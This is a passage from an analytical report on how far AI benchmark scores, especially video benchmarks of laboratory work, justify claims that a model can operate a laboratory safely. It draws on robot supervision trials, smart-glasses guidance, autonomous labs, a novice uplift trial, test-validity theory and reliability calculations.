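| What type of failure is it? | 38.5 | 73.2 | 48.7 | 30.7 |

The trained model could still follow the robot's actions in new surroundings, but it became much worse at judging them. In familiar scenes, it beat the untrained Qwen3-VL-8B by 31 points at detecting failures and by 35 at judging their severity. With new objects and scenes, those leads shrank to 8 and 3 points. Most of what it had learned about judging failures applied only to the objects and scenes it had trained on. The new scenes were still simulated, and a real laboratory would probably differ from the training data even more.

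The severity and safety labels also need careful interpretation. One example of a safety failure is a robot that holds a glass rod at the wrong angle and so can't put it into the beaker. This causes poor stirring, which could spoil the experiment but is unlikely to hurt anyone.

### From spotting failures to preventing them

*LabRobFail* then used the trained model as a supervisor in a closed loop. Two controllers, OpenVLA and ACT, turned camera images into arm movements. When the supervisor detected a failure, it wrote a correction, which a fixed dictionary translated into movement commands. Each controller attempted each of its tasks 25 times with the supervisor. The published percentages are consistent with 25 attempts per task without the supervisor, too.

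| Task | Controller | Success alone | Success with supervisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up an object | OpenVLA | 76% | 84% |
| Place an object | OpenVLA | 48% | 52% |
| Pour | OpenVLA | 16% | 28% |
| Open the drying oven | OpenVLA | 28% | 40% |
| Close the drying oven | OpenVLA | 12% | 20% |
| Pick up an object | ACT | 64% | 68% |
| Place an object | ACT | 52% | 60% |
| Pour | ACT | 32% | 48% |

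The gains range from 4 to 16 points, but a 4-point gain is only one extra success in 25 attempts. Even the largest gain, from 8 successful pours to 12, could easily be luck. Across all eight rows, the robots succeeded in 82 of 200 attempts alone and 100 of 200 with the supervisor, a gain of nine points with a margin of error of about nine points. Success rose in every row, so the supervisor probably helped, though perhaps only a little.

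The gain is small for a model that detects 90.8% of failures. If the supervisor had prevented nine in ten failures, the robots would have succeeded in about 188 of the 200 attempts. The actual improvement is equivalent to preventing about 15% of the failures.

A correct detection leads to a successful pour only if the supervisor notices the failure early enough and proposes the right correction, the correction is translated into a suitable movement, and the arm performs that movement. Some failures can't be undone even when the model correctly reports them, such as when the liquid has already missed the beaker. *LabRobFail* names the fixed dictionary as one limit on recovery, and the purely simulated training data as an obstacle to using the system in real laboratories.

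The result also shows why a benchmark should report how early a model detects an error. Two models could both score 90% even if one notices a misplaced flask before the pour, while the experiment can still be saved, and the other notices only the spill afterwards.

### Smart glasses with live guidance

The LabOS glasses let a model trained on laboratory video assist people during real experiments. According to Cong and colleagues, the glasses weigh less than 85 grams and send video to a server in segments of 5 to 10 seconds. The model examines four frames per second, compares the work with the protocol, and returns instructions or warnings that the wearer sees on the display or hears.

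Four frames per second is a much higher sampling rate than most benchmarks use. At that rate, a hand operation of average length in *FineBio* would appear in three or four frames. The delay is a bigger limitation, because putting a used tip into a clean tube takes about a second, and a warning based on a 5-to-10-second segment will usually come too late to prevent it. The system is better suited to slower errors, such as a wrong incubation time or a tube left open.

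Cong and colleagues describe two uses of the system with people. In the first, two researchers wore the glasses during stem-cell projects. The system followed one experiment step by step and could flag lapses in sterile technique or wrong incubation times. In the second, it recorded an experienced researcher so that a novice could learn. These uses show that the system can run during real work, but Cong and colleagues don't report how many warnings it gave, how many were right, or how many errors it missed.

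The second use comes closer to measuring a benefit. The team recorded experts making cancer cells produce more of a certain protein, then used the glasses to guide junior scientists through the same work. The juniors reached an efficiency of more than 80%. Scientific American reports that they had only one week of LabOS training and that their results were virtually indistinguishable from the experts'. Cong, a professor who co-leads the project, told the magazine that he couldn't tell the difference.

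Cong and colleagues do not say how many junior scientists took part or describe a comparison group that learned without the glasses. Jia and colleagues estimate that manual techniques take only days to learn under supervision, so the juniors might have done just as well after a week of training with a colleague.

Even if the glasses helped, the live warnings may not have been the reason. The juniors also had step-by-step instructions based on expert recordings, which could be useful without a model that recognises mistakes. To test this, researchers could give one group the instructions alone and another the instructions with warnings, then have someone assess the cells without knowing which group they came from. Kourosh Darvish of the University of Toronto, who was not involved in LabOS, told Scientific American that shared standards and validation will be critical as such systems take an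 active part in experiments.

The results from the glasses don't yet show that the model's reported 90% accuracy at detecting errors leads to better experiments. That accuracy was measured on recordings, and the result with junior scientists doesn't show how much error detection contributed.

### A robot guided by photographs

Models have a better record when a machine does the handling. *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI agents could program a liquid-handling robot, which moves small volumes of liquid between tubes and plates, to join pieces of DNA. In simulation, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview got full marks in all ten runs. Nine human experts, who had up to five hours and no help from AI, scored 20% on average.

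The experts' low score reflects both their knowledge of biology and the difficulty of writing error-free code for an unfamiliar machine, so it doesn't mean they would fail to join the DNA by hand.

The team then tried the task on a physical robot with an older model, OpenAI's o4-mini-high. A webcam photographed the robot's deck, the surface that holds its plates, tips and other equipment. The model had to work out from these photographs where everything was, and it calculated the volumes and wrote the program. In all three experiments, DNA sequencing confirmed that the pieces had joined correctly.

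A human assistant made the task considerably easier:

| The model's part | The assistant's part |
|---|---|
| Find the plates, tips and equipment in the photographs | State which wells held which reagents and DNA, and how concentrated the DNA was |
| Calculate the volumes | Supply the manufacturer's instructions |
| Write the program | Load the program and run it |
| Correct the program | Copy the robot's exact error messages back to the model |

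The photographs showed large objects in fixed places. Clear liquids in neighbouring wells look the same on camera, so the assistant supplied the information that the photographs could not. The experiment also used a commercial kit with the manufacturer's own test DNA, which is included to show that the kit works. The team did not repeat the experiment without photographs, so nobody knows how much the model relied on them.

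Three successes out of three are encouraging, but the 95% confidence interval for the true success rate extends down to 29%.

In this case, the model did better on the physical robot than in simulation, and Liu and colleagues suggest that feedback was the reason. In simulation, the model could check its program but often didn't check it thoroughly. At the real machine, the assistant kept returning error messages until the program ran, and the model usually fixed each error at the first attempt. A benchmark that allows only one answer can therefore underestimate a model that corrects itself well.

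This kind of feedback works only for errors that the machine can detect. If a program names a plate the robot doesn't recognise, the robot reports an error. If someone has put the wrong liquid in a well, the program runs without an error and produces the wrong result.

### Who keeps an autonomous laboratory running?

AutoDNA, a laboratory at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, is much more automated. 江 (2026) reports in *人工智能原生科学实验室AutoDNA装置问世* that its AI agents search the literature, choose reagents, design the procedure, write the code, run the instruments and use the results to plan the next round. In one demonstration, the laboratory stored digital information in DNA and read it back correctly after 11,382 hardware operations. The work appeared in *Nature* on 4 November 2026.

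Such a long run requires far greater reliability than any video benchmark score suggests. If every operation had to work and one in a thousand failed at random, a run of 11,382 operations would finish without a failure only about once in 90,000 attempts. With one failure in ten thousand, the chance would be about 32%. A real system doesn't need every operation to work the first time, as long as failures are detected and corrected.

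AutoDNA achieves much of this without having to interpret scenes as a person would. Each instrument comes with a written description of what it can do and a standard way for the agents to use it. The control system checks programs, tracks each instrument's state and schedules the work. A model in this system doesn't have to recognise a centrifuge in a video, because the software already records which instrument is the centrifuge and whether it is running. A model that scores poorly on a video benchmark could therefore still succeed in a laboratory built this way.

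Turner (2026) notes in *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* that people still built and configured the laboratory, prepared the reagents and restocked supplies. They also helped with a few equipment failures and interpreted some of the results. The demonstrations covered work with DNA and similar molecules, but not with living cells or animals. Video benchmarks try to test much of this human work, such as preparing a solution or finding out why a machine has stopped.

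The system runs the generated code in a simulation first, which can catch a mistake such as taking a measurement before the sample is in the instrument. Turner points out that this check addresses errors in execution, and that whether an experiment should take place needs a separate assessment. Haibo Chen, one of AutoDNA's developers, has said the laboratory would need explicit human authorisation steps and a way to monitor and pause experiments.

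A system can also complete every operation and still get the science wrong. AutoDNA's storage demonstration has a built-in check, because the recovered information either matches the original or doesn't, but many experiments have no such check. Scientific American's *The lab never sleeps. Can the science keep up?* gives the example of the A-Lab in Berkeley, whose team reported in 2023 that it had autonomously made dozens of new materials within days. Outside researchers questioned the work, and a correction followed. A video of the A-Lab's robots working without error would not have settled those questions.

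### Novices with and without language models

The best-designed test of whether AI advice improves laboratory work is Active Site's 2025 trial with novices. METR (2026), a research group that evaluates AI models, reports that by early 2025 OpenAI's o3 had outscored 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. It says the trial seemed necessary because nobody knew whether a novice could use such a model to do work they couldn't otherwise do.

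In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to two groups. The 76 people in one group could use the internet, including YouTube, but no language models. The 77 in the other could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Everyone had four hours of training in using language models, then up to 39 four-hour laboratory sessions between June and August 2025. Nobody gave them protocols or showed them how to use the equipment. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group each sample came from.

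The participants could attempt five tasks. The success rates below follow from the published differences and ratios between the groups.

| Task | Internet only | Internet and language models |
|---|---|---|
| Pipette accurately | 77.6% | 81.8% |
| Keep cells growing | 55.3% | 68.8% |
| Join pieces of DNA | 18.4% | 15.6% |
| Produce a harmless virus | 11.8% | 18.2% |
| Measure an amount of RNA | 6.6% | 10.4% |
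| Complete the second, third and fourth tasks (main outcome) | 6.6% | 5.2% |

On the main outcome, 5 people succeeded with the internet alone and 4 succeeded with both the internet and language models. The difference is not statistically significant (P = 0.759). So few people succeeded that the trial could not rule out a substantial effect in either direction. The 95% confidence interval for the language-model group's success rate runs from about a quarter of the internet-only group's rate to 2.6 times that rate.

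The trial was too small because the work was harder than expected. Subject experts and experienced forecasters had predicted that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the other group would complete the sequence. At the internet group's actual success rate, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, so the lack of a significant difference doesn't mean that the models were useless.

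The other results suggest a modest benefit. The clearest was in cell culture, where people with language models succeeded about six days earlier on average. Their higher success rate narrowly missed statistical significance in the full trial (P = 0.059) but reached it among people who attended nearly all the sessions (79.7% against 62.5%). The group with language models was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the team tracked. In a later analysis that combined all five tasks, success on a typical task was an estimated 1.4 times as likely with language models (plausible range 0.74 to 2.62).

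Novices gained much more from language models in tests at a computer than at the bench. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), access to language models raised their accuracy from about 5% to more than 17%. On the Virology Capabilities Test, their average score rose from 5.1% to 27.7%. The computer and bench studies had different participants and tasks, so the size of the gap is uncertain. But a prediction of the bench results based on the computer results would probably have been far too high.

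### What the participants found useful

People in both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single language model. Hong and colleagues suggest that a demonstration may be better than text at teaching skills such as sterile technique or judging by eye whether cells are healthy.

The ranking is weaker evidence than it appears. People who found language models helpful could choose between products from three companies, which may have split their votes, while YouTube had no comparable rival. A resource can also feel helpful without improving the result. Participants who searched YouTube more often did somewhat better at cell culture, but the difference could have been due to chance, or more determined participants may have both searched more and done better. Both groups had access to YouTube, so the trial can't show how they would have done without it.

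Between the second and eighth weeks, the people who had language models came to think the models helped them less, while the people without them increasingly believed that models would have helped. Both groups reported similar effort and frustration, so the tasks themselves probably weren't the only reason the people with models lost confidence in them.

Participants in the trial could also send the models photographs, and about 60% did so at least once. Those who sent more were no more likely to succeed at cell culture, but this can't show whether photographs help, because people may send more when things are going badly and the count left out images sent to Claude.

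### Wrong advice in 2025

A later analysis by SecureBio and RAND changes how the trial should be interpreted. Rodriguez and colleagues found that the models often gave wrong advice in the DNA-joining task, and that only 29 of the 60 people who had language models and requested materials used pieces and a method that could work.

Only 12 of the 77 people (16%) succeeded at this task, but we can roughly estimate how many would have succeeded with better help. If everyone who requested materials had received correct advice and then succeeded as often as those who had the right pieces and method, the number would have been about 25 (32%). If the advice had stayed the same but a perfect assistant had corrected every error at the bench, it would have been 29 (38%).

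Both estimates are optimistic, because people who chose the wrong DNA may also have been less skilled with their hands, and no real assistant corrects every error. Still, the two improvements look similar in size, so better answers to written questions could have helped about as much as a model that watched people work, even though this was bench work.

Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of the consequential mistakes, and conclude that a new trial might show a larger benefit. A larger benefit seems likely for choosing materials, where a wrong answer made success impossible, but is less certain for the whole sequence, because each person also had to carry out several other difficult steps. The models gave better advice in a rerun of old conversations, but this does not show that a novice would understand the advice, follow it and get the right product.

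### What a trial of text advice can say about video tests

The novice trial is good reason to doubt that high test scores lead directly to better laboratory work. The same doubt applies to video benchmarks, which also leave out much of what happens between a correct answer and a finished experiment. Someone still has to see the answer, believe it, understand it and act on it in time.

The trial can't show how much a model that watches would help. Participants had to notice a problem and ask about it, whereas an assistant with a camera could point out errors they had missed. Such an assistant might help more than the models in the trial did, or less if it misread the scene or interrupted so often that people ignored it. Hong and colleagues suggest that novices may need interfaces that can demonstrate a technique, and mention augmented reality, which the LabOS glasses use, as one possibility.

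The popularity of YouTube does not show that a model with a high score on a video benchmark would be a good teacher. A benchmark tests whether a model understands what someone else has done, not whether it can show a person what to do, as a tutorial does. A model could be excellent at recognising a badly held pipette and still be unable to explain how to hold it properly. A simple program that played the right ten-second clip at the right moment might help a beginner a great deal, although it would score zero on *ExpVid*.

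The trial also can't show whether a higher-scoring model helps people more than a lower-scoring one, because participants could switch freely between models. *LabRobFail* can't show this either, since it tested only one supervisor. A direct test would assign each of several models with clearly different scores on the same video benchmark to a separate group of people or robots doing the same work, then compare the number of successful experiments. If the groups with higher-scoring models generally had more successful experiments, laboratories would have some reason to use the scores when choosing a model.

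## What may be concluded from a score, and what would justify a claim of safe operation?

A score on a video benchmark is evidence of how well a model answers questions like those in the benchmark. No published score justifies the much stronger claim that the model can operate a laboratory safely. Medicine, the armed forces and driver licensing have long had the same difficulty with tests of people. Their experience shows what kind of evidence is missing, and a simple calculation shows how much of it a laboratory would need.

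### Four links between a score and a decision

Michael Kane, a specialist in educational testing, treats validity as a property of the conclusion someone draws from a score, not of the test itself, so the same test can be valid for one use and invalid for another. *Validation of educational assessments* (Cook and Hatala, 2016) explains this approach for medical exams, and *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) adapts it to AI benchmarks.

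Suppose a model catches 90% of the errors in a video benchmark, and a laboratory wants it to direct a robot that washes cells overnight with nobody present. The score supports that decision only if four inferences hold.

| Link | What has to be true | What a video benchmark supplies | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring | The marks reflect the quality of the answers | Reference answers, and the same marking for every model | Heavier penalties for dangerous mistakes |
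| Generalisation | The model would score about the same on other questions of this kind | Hundreds or thousands of questions | A representative sample of laboratories, people and mistakes |
| Extrapolation | The score predicts performance in real work | Realistic footage, in some cases | Bench results for the same models |
| Decision | That performance is good enough for this use | Very little | The costs of missed errors, false alarms and delays |

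Scoring is usually the soundest step in the argument, though an answer is occasionally disputable. Its main weakness is that most benchmarks give every question in a task equal weight, so a model loses as many points for misnaming a syringe as for missing an acid spill.

Freiesleben and Zezulka list three conditions that are together enough to justify generalising from a test score. The test data must be independent of the model, which rules out training on them. The questions must be independent samples from a single population, and there must be enough of them. Video benchmarks often meet only the last condition. *ExpVid* has 7,800 questions but only 390 films, and many questions therefore share a laboratory and a narrator. Another thousand questions about the same films would add little evidence of how a model performs on different ones.

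Rankings may change less than scores when the test data change. Freiesleben and Zezulka describe how researchers rebuilt ImageNet, an image-recognition test, by following the original method. Models did about 11% to 14% worse on the new pictures, but their order stayed the same. A laboratory therefore has more reason to expect the stronger of two models to stay ahead than to expect a score of 90% to stay at 90%. Even the ranking is only likely to hold if the task stays much the same. In *LABSHIELD*, the model with the highest multiple-choice accuracy underestimated the danger in almost half of the risky tasks.

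The decision needs its own evidence. Cook and Hatala note, for example, that the PSA blood test for prostate cancer is reliable and strongly associated with the disease, yet doctors no longer widely recommend it for screening. It often gives a high reading when there is no cancer, which leads to unnecessary biopsies, and treating the cancers it does find often doesn't help the patient. An assistant that catches most errors but often stops experiments that are going well could likewise do more harm than good.

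Even a practical exam on real equipment may not be enough to justify a claim of safe operation. *Preliminary validity evidence for a platform-specific assessment tool* examines a checklist for assessing people who set up a surgical robot. Participants work on a functioning machine, and independent raters score them. The evidence supports using the checklist in training, but not yet for accreditation.

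Kane compares the links in the argument to the spans of a bridge, because the failure of one can be enough to defeat the conclusion. Adding questions to a benchmark would strengthen only generalisation. Extrapolation needs work much more, because almost no paper except *LabRobFail* reports both a test score and a practical result for the same model.

### Knowing, showing and doing

In 1990, George Miller argued that exams for medical students tested too much knowledge and too little of how the students would behave with a patient. Witheridge, Ferns and Scott-Smith (2019), in *Revisiting Miller’s pyramid in medical education*, describe the four levels of competence that Miller proposed. For washing cells, they might look like this:

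| Level | Example | Suitable test |
|---|---|---|
| Knows | States how long to spin the tube | Multiple-choice questions |
| Knows how | Explains what to do if the tube is still cloudy | Essays and problem-solving exercises |
| Shows how | Washes cells in front of an examiner | Practical exam |
| Does | Washes cells on an ordinary working day | Observation and records at work |

The level a video benchmark reaches depends on the model's intended job. If the model will direct a robot, the benchmark reaches "knows how" at most, because the model only comments on someone else's work. If the model will only watch and warn, answering questions about footage comes closer to "shows how", since watching is a large part of that job. But the model would also have to decide when to speak, and most benchmarks don't test this because they prompt it with a question.

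The step from "shows how" to "does" also matters because conditions in everyday lab work can differ from those in a test. The camera lens may be dirty, someone may have moved the tube rack, or the centrifuge may be a new model with a different display. Education for people often doesn't measure this step. *Exploring the activities and outcomes of digital teaching and learning*, a review of practical training in health and social care, found 42 studies that measured whether students could show a skill, and none that measured whether they later used it independently with patients.

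### How well do cheaper tests predict practical skill in people?

The US Air Force ran one of the larger comparisons, hoping to replace an expensive practical exam. *Assessing the Substitutability of Surrogate Measures of Job Performance* (Laue, Teachout and Harville, 1992) analysed results from 1,491 airmen in eight jobs, including jet engine mechanic and air traffic controller. In the practical exam, examiners watched the airmen carry out tasks and checked each step. In an interview version, the airmen described the steps and could point to the tools. Airmen in four of the jobs also took a multiple-choice test.

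The table gives correlations, where 0 means two sets of scores are unrelated and 1 means they match perfectly. The last column converts each correlation into the chance that, of two people, the one with the higher test score is also better at the practical task, assuming scores follow a bell curve.

| Cheaper test | Practical task | Correlation | Higher scorer is also better in practice |
|---|---|---|---|
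| Airmen describe the steps | Doing the job tasks | 0.73 | 76% |
| Airmen answer multiple-choice questions | Doing the job tasks | 0.59 | 70% |
| School pupils take a standard science test | Doing simple experiments | about 0.45 | 65% |
| Surgeons look for errors in models of operations | Removing a cyst | 0.69 | 75% |
| Surgeons look for errors in models of operations | Closing a cut in the bowel | 0.54 | 69% |

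Guessing would identify the better of two people 50% of the time, so all these tests are informative. Laue and colleagues' first requirement for a substitute for the practical exam was a correlation of 0.90, at which a test would identify the better person 86% of the time. None of the tests reached 0.90, and the best result for any single job was 0.88. The written test still predicted practical exam results much better than supervisors' ratings, which had average correlations with the exam of between 0.25 and 0.33.

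The surgical result is the closest to error detection. In *Surgical skill is predicted by the ability to detect errors* (2005), Bann, Khan and colleagues showed 22 synthetic models of common procedures, some with deliberate mistakes, to 38 surgeons. The surgeons who found more of the mistakes tended to operate better on the bench. With so few participants, though, the true correlation for the bowel task could be from about 0.25 to 0.75.

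In *What We've Learned About Assessing Hands-On Science*, Shavelson and Baxter (1992) describe watching more than 300 pupils do experiments such as finding out which paper towel holds the most water. Some pupils did well on one experiment and badly on another. Shavelson and Baxter estimate that judging one pupil accurately would take perhaps 10 to 20 experiments. One impressive demonstration of a model at the bench would therefore also be weak evidence of its competence. Computer simulations gave a good estimate of a class's average, but couldn't replace the practical work for judging an individual.

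They also describe a teacher who knew about the paper towel test and taught pupils to soak each towel for at least ten minutes, although a few seconds would do. The pupils learned the procedure without learning why it worked. A model trained on videos like those in a benchmark could do the same.

Correlations in people between recognising errors and performing well probably overstate how well a recognition test can predict a model's performance. A surgeon who can see that a stitch is wrong has usually put in thousands of stitches, and that practice produces both skills. A model can learn to recognise a bad stitch from pictures without any practice. Even a high correlation would not show that anyone is good enough to work alone, because it only reflects who is better.

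### A video test that predicts accidents

The hazard perception test for drivers resembles a live video benchmark more than any of these exams do. People watch traffic filmed from the driver's seat and respond as soon as they notice a hazard. Those who respond slowly tend to have more crashes and to brake heavily more often on real roads, according to *Visual motion sensitivity and driving performance and safety*, a research review.

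Horswill, Hill and Wetton (2015), in *Can a video-based hazard perception test … predict crash involvement?*, report that drivers in Queensland, Australia, who failed the test were 25% more likely than those who passed to have a crash while driving in the following year (95% interval 6% to 48%). The comparison adjusts for age, sex and how much people drove. SWOV's *How useful is hazard perception as part of driver training and driving test?* adds that those who failed had to drive under restrictions that year, such as not driving in the dark, so the difference might otherwise have been larger.

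This is good evidence that a video test can provide some information about real danger, but a test result is weak evidence about any one driver. If 8% of the people who passed had a crash within a year, a 25% higher risk would mean that 10% of those who failed had one and 90% did not.

There is also some evidence that using the test makes roads safer. The Association for Psychological Science's *Learning How to Look Leads to Safer Drivers* reports that including hazard perception in licensing reduced accidents by an estimated 11%, or nearly 10,000 a year. Part of the benefit may come from people practising for the test. Applicants in Britain also have to drive on the road with an examiner, so a good score on the video test is not enough to earn a licence.

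Researchers have had to recheck such tests when the images or the roads changed. Britain replaced its filmed clips with computer-generated ones in 2015, and Helman, Weekley and Marino, in *Validation of CGI hazard perception clips*, tested whether the new clips still separated experienced drivers from people without a licence. Wu, Sun and Gu (2021), in *Development and validity of a hazard prediction test for Chinese drivers*, made a new test from Chinese road footage because tests developed elsewhere may not distinguish experienced from inexperienced drivers in developing countries. A benchmark built from polished JoVE films needs a similar check before anyone relies on it for a crowded teaching laboratory.

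### Small error rates over many steps

A model's score per question can be much higher than its success rate on a whole procedure. If each step succeeds with probability *r*, and errors are independent, a procedure of *n* steps succeeds with probability *r*ⁿ. At 95% per step, a 20-step procedure succeeds only about 36% of the time (0.95²⁰).

| Reliability per step | 5 steps | 20 steps | 63 steps |
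|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 59% | 12% | 0.1% |
| 95% | 77% | 36% | 4% |
| 99% | 95% | 82% | 53% |
| 99.9% | 99.5% | 98% | 94% |

The last column matches the length of the 63-step chemical procedure in *ExpVid*. To complete 20 steps 95% of the time, a system would need to be about 99.7% reliable at each step.

Real errors often aren't independent. Suppose a fogged camera ruins every step in 5% of runs, while all other runs go perfectly. Each step still succeeds 95% of the time, but so does the whole procedure. Suppose instead that a model always gets the same one of 20 steps wrong and the rest right, perhaps because it can't tell a used pipette tip from a fresh one. Its average is again 95% per step, but it never completes the procedure correctly. An average of 95% is therefore compatible with any success rate from 0 to 95%. Benchmarks could narrow this range by also reporting how often a model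 gets every step of an experiment right.

Correcting errors also raises the success rate. If a system that is 95% reliable at each step notices and repairs half of its errors before they do damage, its success rate over 20 steps rises from 36% to 60%. If it repairs nine in ten, the rate rises to 90%. A laboratory may therefore gain more from a system that checks its work than from one that is slightly more accurate at the first attempt, provided that the errors can be undone, unlike adding acid to bleach.

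### What 300 runs without a failure would prove

A system that completes 300 runs without a dangerous failure could still have a failure rate of about 1%. The 95% upper bound is the failure rate *p* at which 300 clean runs in a row would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − *p*)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099

If a system completes a series of runs with no dangerous failures, the upper 95% confidence bound on its failure rate is roughly 3 divided by the number of runs. In a laboratory that does 5,000 runs a year, a 1% failure rate would mean 50 dangerous failures a year. Lowering the bound to one in a thousand would take about 3,000 runs without a failure, and lowering it to one in ten thousand would take about 30,000.

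The calculation assumes that the runs are independent and come from the same conditions as future use, assumptions like those that Freiesleben and Zezulka set for generalisation. If the 300 runs took place in ten laboratories, and the model either always succeeds or always fails in a given laboratory, the evidence amounts to ten trials. The upper bound then applies to the share of laboratories in which the model would fail, and it rises to 26%.

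The runs must also give the system a chance to fail. If a hazard arises in only 1% of ordinary runs, 300 runs contain about three. A model that recognised all three could still miss up to 63% of such hazards, by the same formula. Waiting for hazards to occur naturally is therefore inefficient as well as dangerous. Cook and Hatala say that one advantage of simulation in medicine is that examiners can stage rare conditions and risky tasks without endangering a patient.

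An update to the model, a new camera or a different brand of tube can make earlier runs less relevant. A laboratory would not always have to start again, but it would need a reason to believe the change didn't affect safety.

### What question sets are good for

Question sets remain necessary because bench trials are so expensive. The 2025 novice trial offered participants almost 24,000 laboratory hours in total. A model can answer 1,000 image questions for less than $2,000, even at the highest cost per task that Artificial Analysis measured, and researchers can repeat the test the day a new model appears.

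SecureBio's *The Role of Evals in the Biorisk Evidence Hierarchy* argues that tests of biological risk give better evidence than reasoning from first principles, cost much less than wet-lab studies, are easier to repeat, and can help rule out capabilities. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk of developing bioweapons?* adds that benchmarks are the only evaluations that people can easily compare over time and between companies. Both arguments apply equally well to tests of laboratory skill. Question sets can also help locate a weakness, as the caption tests on *BEAKER* did.

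A low score can be more decisive than a high one. A model that can't distinguish a fresh tip from a used one in sharp footage, with unlimited time, is not ready to guard against contamination at the bench. But this holds only if the job depends on the failed skill and the test measured that skill fairly. AutoDNA's agents, for example, don't need to recognise a centrifuge on camera, and some of the very low pointing scores in *BEAKER* may reflect coordinates on the wrong scale. After checking both conditions, a laboratory can use a question set to decide which models to put through an expensive trial.

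### Tests closer to the work

A stronger test would show the model live video, so that it could not see what comes next, and would count a warning only if it came while someone could still act on it. A warning about a used pipette tip would have to come before the tip enters the clean tube, and a warning about an unmixed tube before the centrifuge starts. The test would report the share of errors caught in time and the number of false alarms per hour.

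The errors would be unannounced. Before each session, the person at the bench would open a sealed card with instructions, usually to work normally but occasionally to make a specified mistake. Someone who doesn't know what is on the card would judge the model's warnings. Most sessions need to be free of planned errors, because otherwise the test would provide little evidence about false alarms in ordinary work.

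Planted errors test only part of lab competence. Batalis (2026) points out in *What Did We Actually Measure?* that a model that finds errors added to published protocols has not directly shown that it can help someone with a failed experiment. Some sessions should therefore continue after the planted error, or begin with a failed result whose cause the model isn't told, so that the model has to ask for measurements and help save the experiment.

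The model should also be allowed to stop or ask, and the scoring should account for the time both take. Suppose an unnecessary stop wastes one hour and a missed error wastes 40. The model should then stop whenever the chance of an error exceeds 1 in 41, or about 2.4%. A model that waits until it is fairly sure of an error would stop far too late, while one that stops at every doubtful frame would make the work impossible. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions doesn't show whether a model can judge its own uncertainty this precisely. A risk of injury would call for a much lower threshold than a risk to the sample.

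To test how a model performs in unfamiliar laboratories, researchers would have to keep whole laboratories out of the training data, not just some of the clips from each. They should also publish the worst laboratory's result next to the average, since a user will work in one laboratory, where the model may do worse than average.

If the model passes these tests, supervised runs with harmless materials could follow. A robot can wash plastic beads instead of cells, or pour coloured water instead of acid, while a person stands by with a stop button. The outcome needs a measurement that doesn't depend on anyone's impression of the video. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) used one with people. Los Alamos employees with no wet-lab experience had to get *E. coli* bacteria to make a particular small protein, and the researchers checked the result with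 mass spectrometry, which identifies molecules by their mass. They also recorded which segments of the work each participant completed, which helps to show where an attempt failed. For a robot, weighing the tubes would reveal many wrong volumes. Runs with water can't test everything, because water doesn't catch fire and flows differently from a thick solution.

Once the model is in real use, the laboratory would need to record accidents, near misses, ruined samples and every occasion when a person overruled the model. The evidence linking the hazard test to safe driving comes largely from similar records of crashes. The laboratory would also need to record the total number of runs, because three incidents in 100 runs would require a very different response from three in 100,000. Near misses are especially useful because they are more common than accidents and reveal problems sooner. People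 may not report them all, so the system should log its own stops and corrections automatically.

A laboratory has to go further up this sequence when a wrong decision carries a higher risk, and Cook and Hatala likewise expect more and better evidence in such cases. A model that drafts notes for a scientist to check could start work after a modest trial. A robot that handles acid overnight needs evidence from every stage, and claims about its safety should go no further than that evidence. Suppose a system washed beads under supervision 100 times in each of 30 laboratories and never did anything dangerous. If the runs within each laboratory were independent, its rate of dangerous failures across those laboratories would be at most about 0.1%. It could still be unsafe in up to about 10% of similar laboratories, and the trial would provide no evidence that it could handle acid safely.
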